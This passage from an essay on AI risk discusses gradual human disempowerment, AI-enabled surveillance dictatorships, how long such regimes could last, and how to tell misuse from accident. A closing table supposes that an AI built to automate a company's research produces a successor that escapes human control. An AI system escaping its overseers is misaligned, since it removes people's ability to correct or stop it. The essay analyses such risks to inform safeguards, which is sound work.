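Timing may decide whether resistance succeeds. Workers can win a strike only while the company still needs them to do work that machines can't. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd likewise can prevent the shooting only while machines can't replace them. Jedlička is therefore right that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but the methods he has in mind would work best early, when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

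It is harder to show that a decline would be permanent than to show that it would happen. Bad governments have usually ended, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that entire social systems can change within a few years. They reply that past systems relied on people and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs, whereas institutions that ran on AI would not have that weakness.

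However, democracy can survive when a government depends less on its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries that guarantee their people rights and a share of AI profits before automating might also keep those guarantees, though the comparison is limited because Norway still depends on its people for much more than taxes.

A fixed set of concepts would also make it harder for institutions run by AI to last indefinitely. Sooner or later they would meet conditions that their concepts didn't cover, such as a new disease or a new kind of political movement, and people could still have ideas that the systems could not. A breakdown might give people a chance to regain control, but it might also kill many of them if they relied on the same systems for food, power and medicine. The inability to form new abstractions therefore makes a permanent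 loss of human influence less likely, but it provides much less protection against a loss that lasts for generations.

### Where misuse ends

Ruthenis classed cheap surveillance by tyrants as misuse, and admitted some worry about a permanent dystopia. Surveillance needs no new abstractions. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers to watch around 16 million people, but they could not read every letter or listen to every conversation. An AI system could read every message in a country, match it to a face and a bank account, and report anyone who seemed likely to organise a protest.

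Such a system would remove several of the usual causes of a dictator's fall. Plotters could not meet in secret, and automated police would not refuse orders or join a revolt. A dictator would still grow old, but surveillance could help a chosen successor take over without opposition.

Whether such a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe depends on how far it extended and how long it lasted. If it covered only one country, the rest of humanity could still shape the future and perhaps help its victims. Either one dictatorship would have to cover the whole world, or every country would have to become a dictatorship separately. If one person or a small group made every important decision and nobody else could ever change that, humanity as a whole would have lost control of its future in the sense that matters, even though the rulers would still be human.

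A dictatorship could also last a long time without being permanent. One with a 2 percent chance of ending each year has only about a 13 percent chance of surviving a century. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the dictatorship would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. To be permanent, it would have to keep lowering that yearly chance toward zero. But even a dictatorship that eventually fell could do permanent harm by killing entire populations or causing a war that humanity did not survive.

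Such a disaster would count as misuse because somebody intended it, but it wouldn't necessarily be smaller, less likely or easier to prevent than an unintended one. Even if fixed-repertoire systems threatened humanity only through misuse, the total risk could be very high, because many governments would like perfect surveillance.

Intentions are also hard to sort into misuse and accident when many people contribute to a result over many years.

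| Case | What people intend | What happens | Misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator automates the secret police | To stay in power forever | Nobody can remove the dictator or any successor | Yes |
| An elected government automates its police, and a later leader abolishes elections | At first, to reduce crime | The later leader uses a system that already exists | Only by the later leader |
| Companies and governments replace workers with AI | To save money and keep up with rivals | People lose their influence over both | No |
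| A company has AI automate its research | To build a better product | A successor escapes human control | No |

Gradual loss of influence is especially hard to classify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls it unintentional and attributes it to many agents instead of one. By the definitions used so far, it is an accident because nobody intends the harm. But it can happen without any machine malfunctioning, and every company might get what it paid for, so someone who looked only for malicious users and faulty systems would miss it.

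The label does matter for choosing safeguards. A company can train its models to refuse a terrorist's request, or it can suspend a customer who uses them for fraud. These measures do little against a government that owns its models or can give orders to the company. Courts, elections and limits on what the police may collect offer better protection, but they have to be in place before the surveillance system is powerful enough to help a leader remove them. For the elected government, the best time to act is while everyone involved still wants only to reduce crime.
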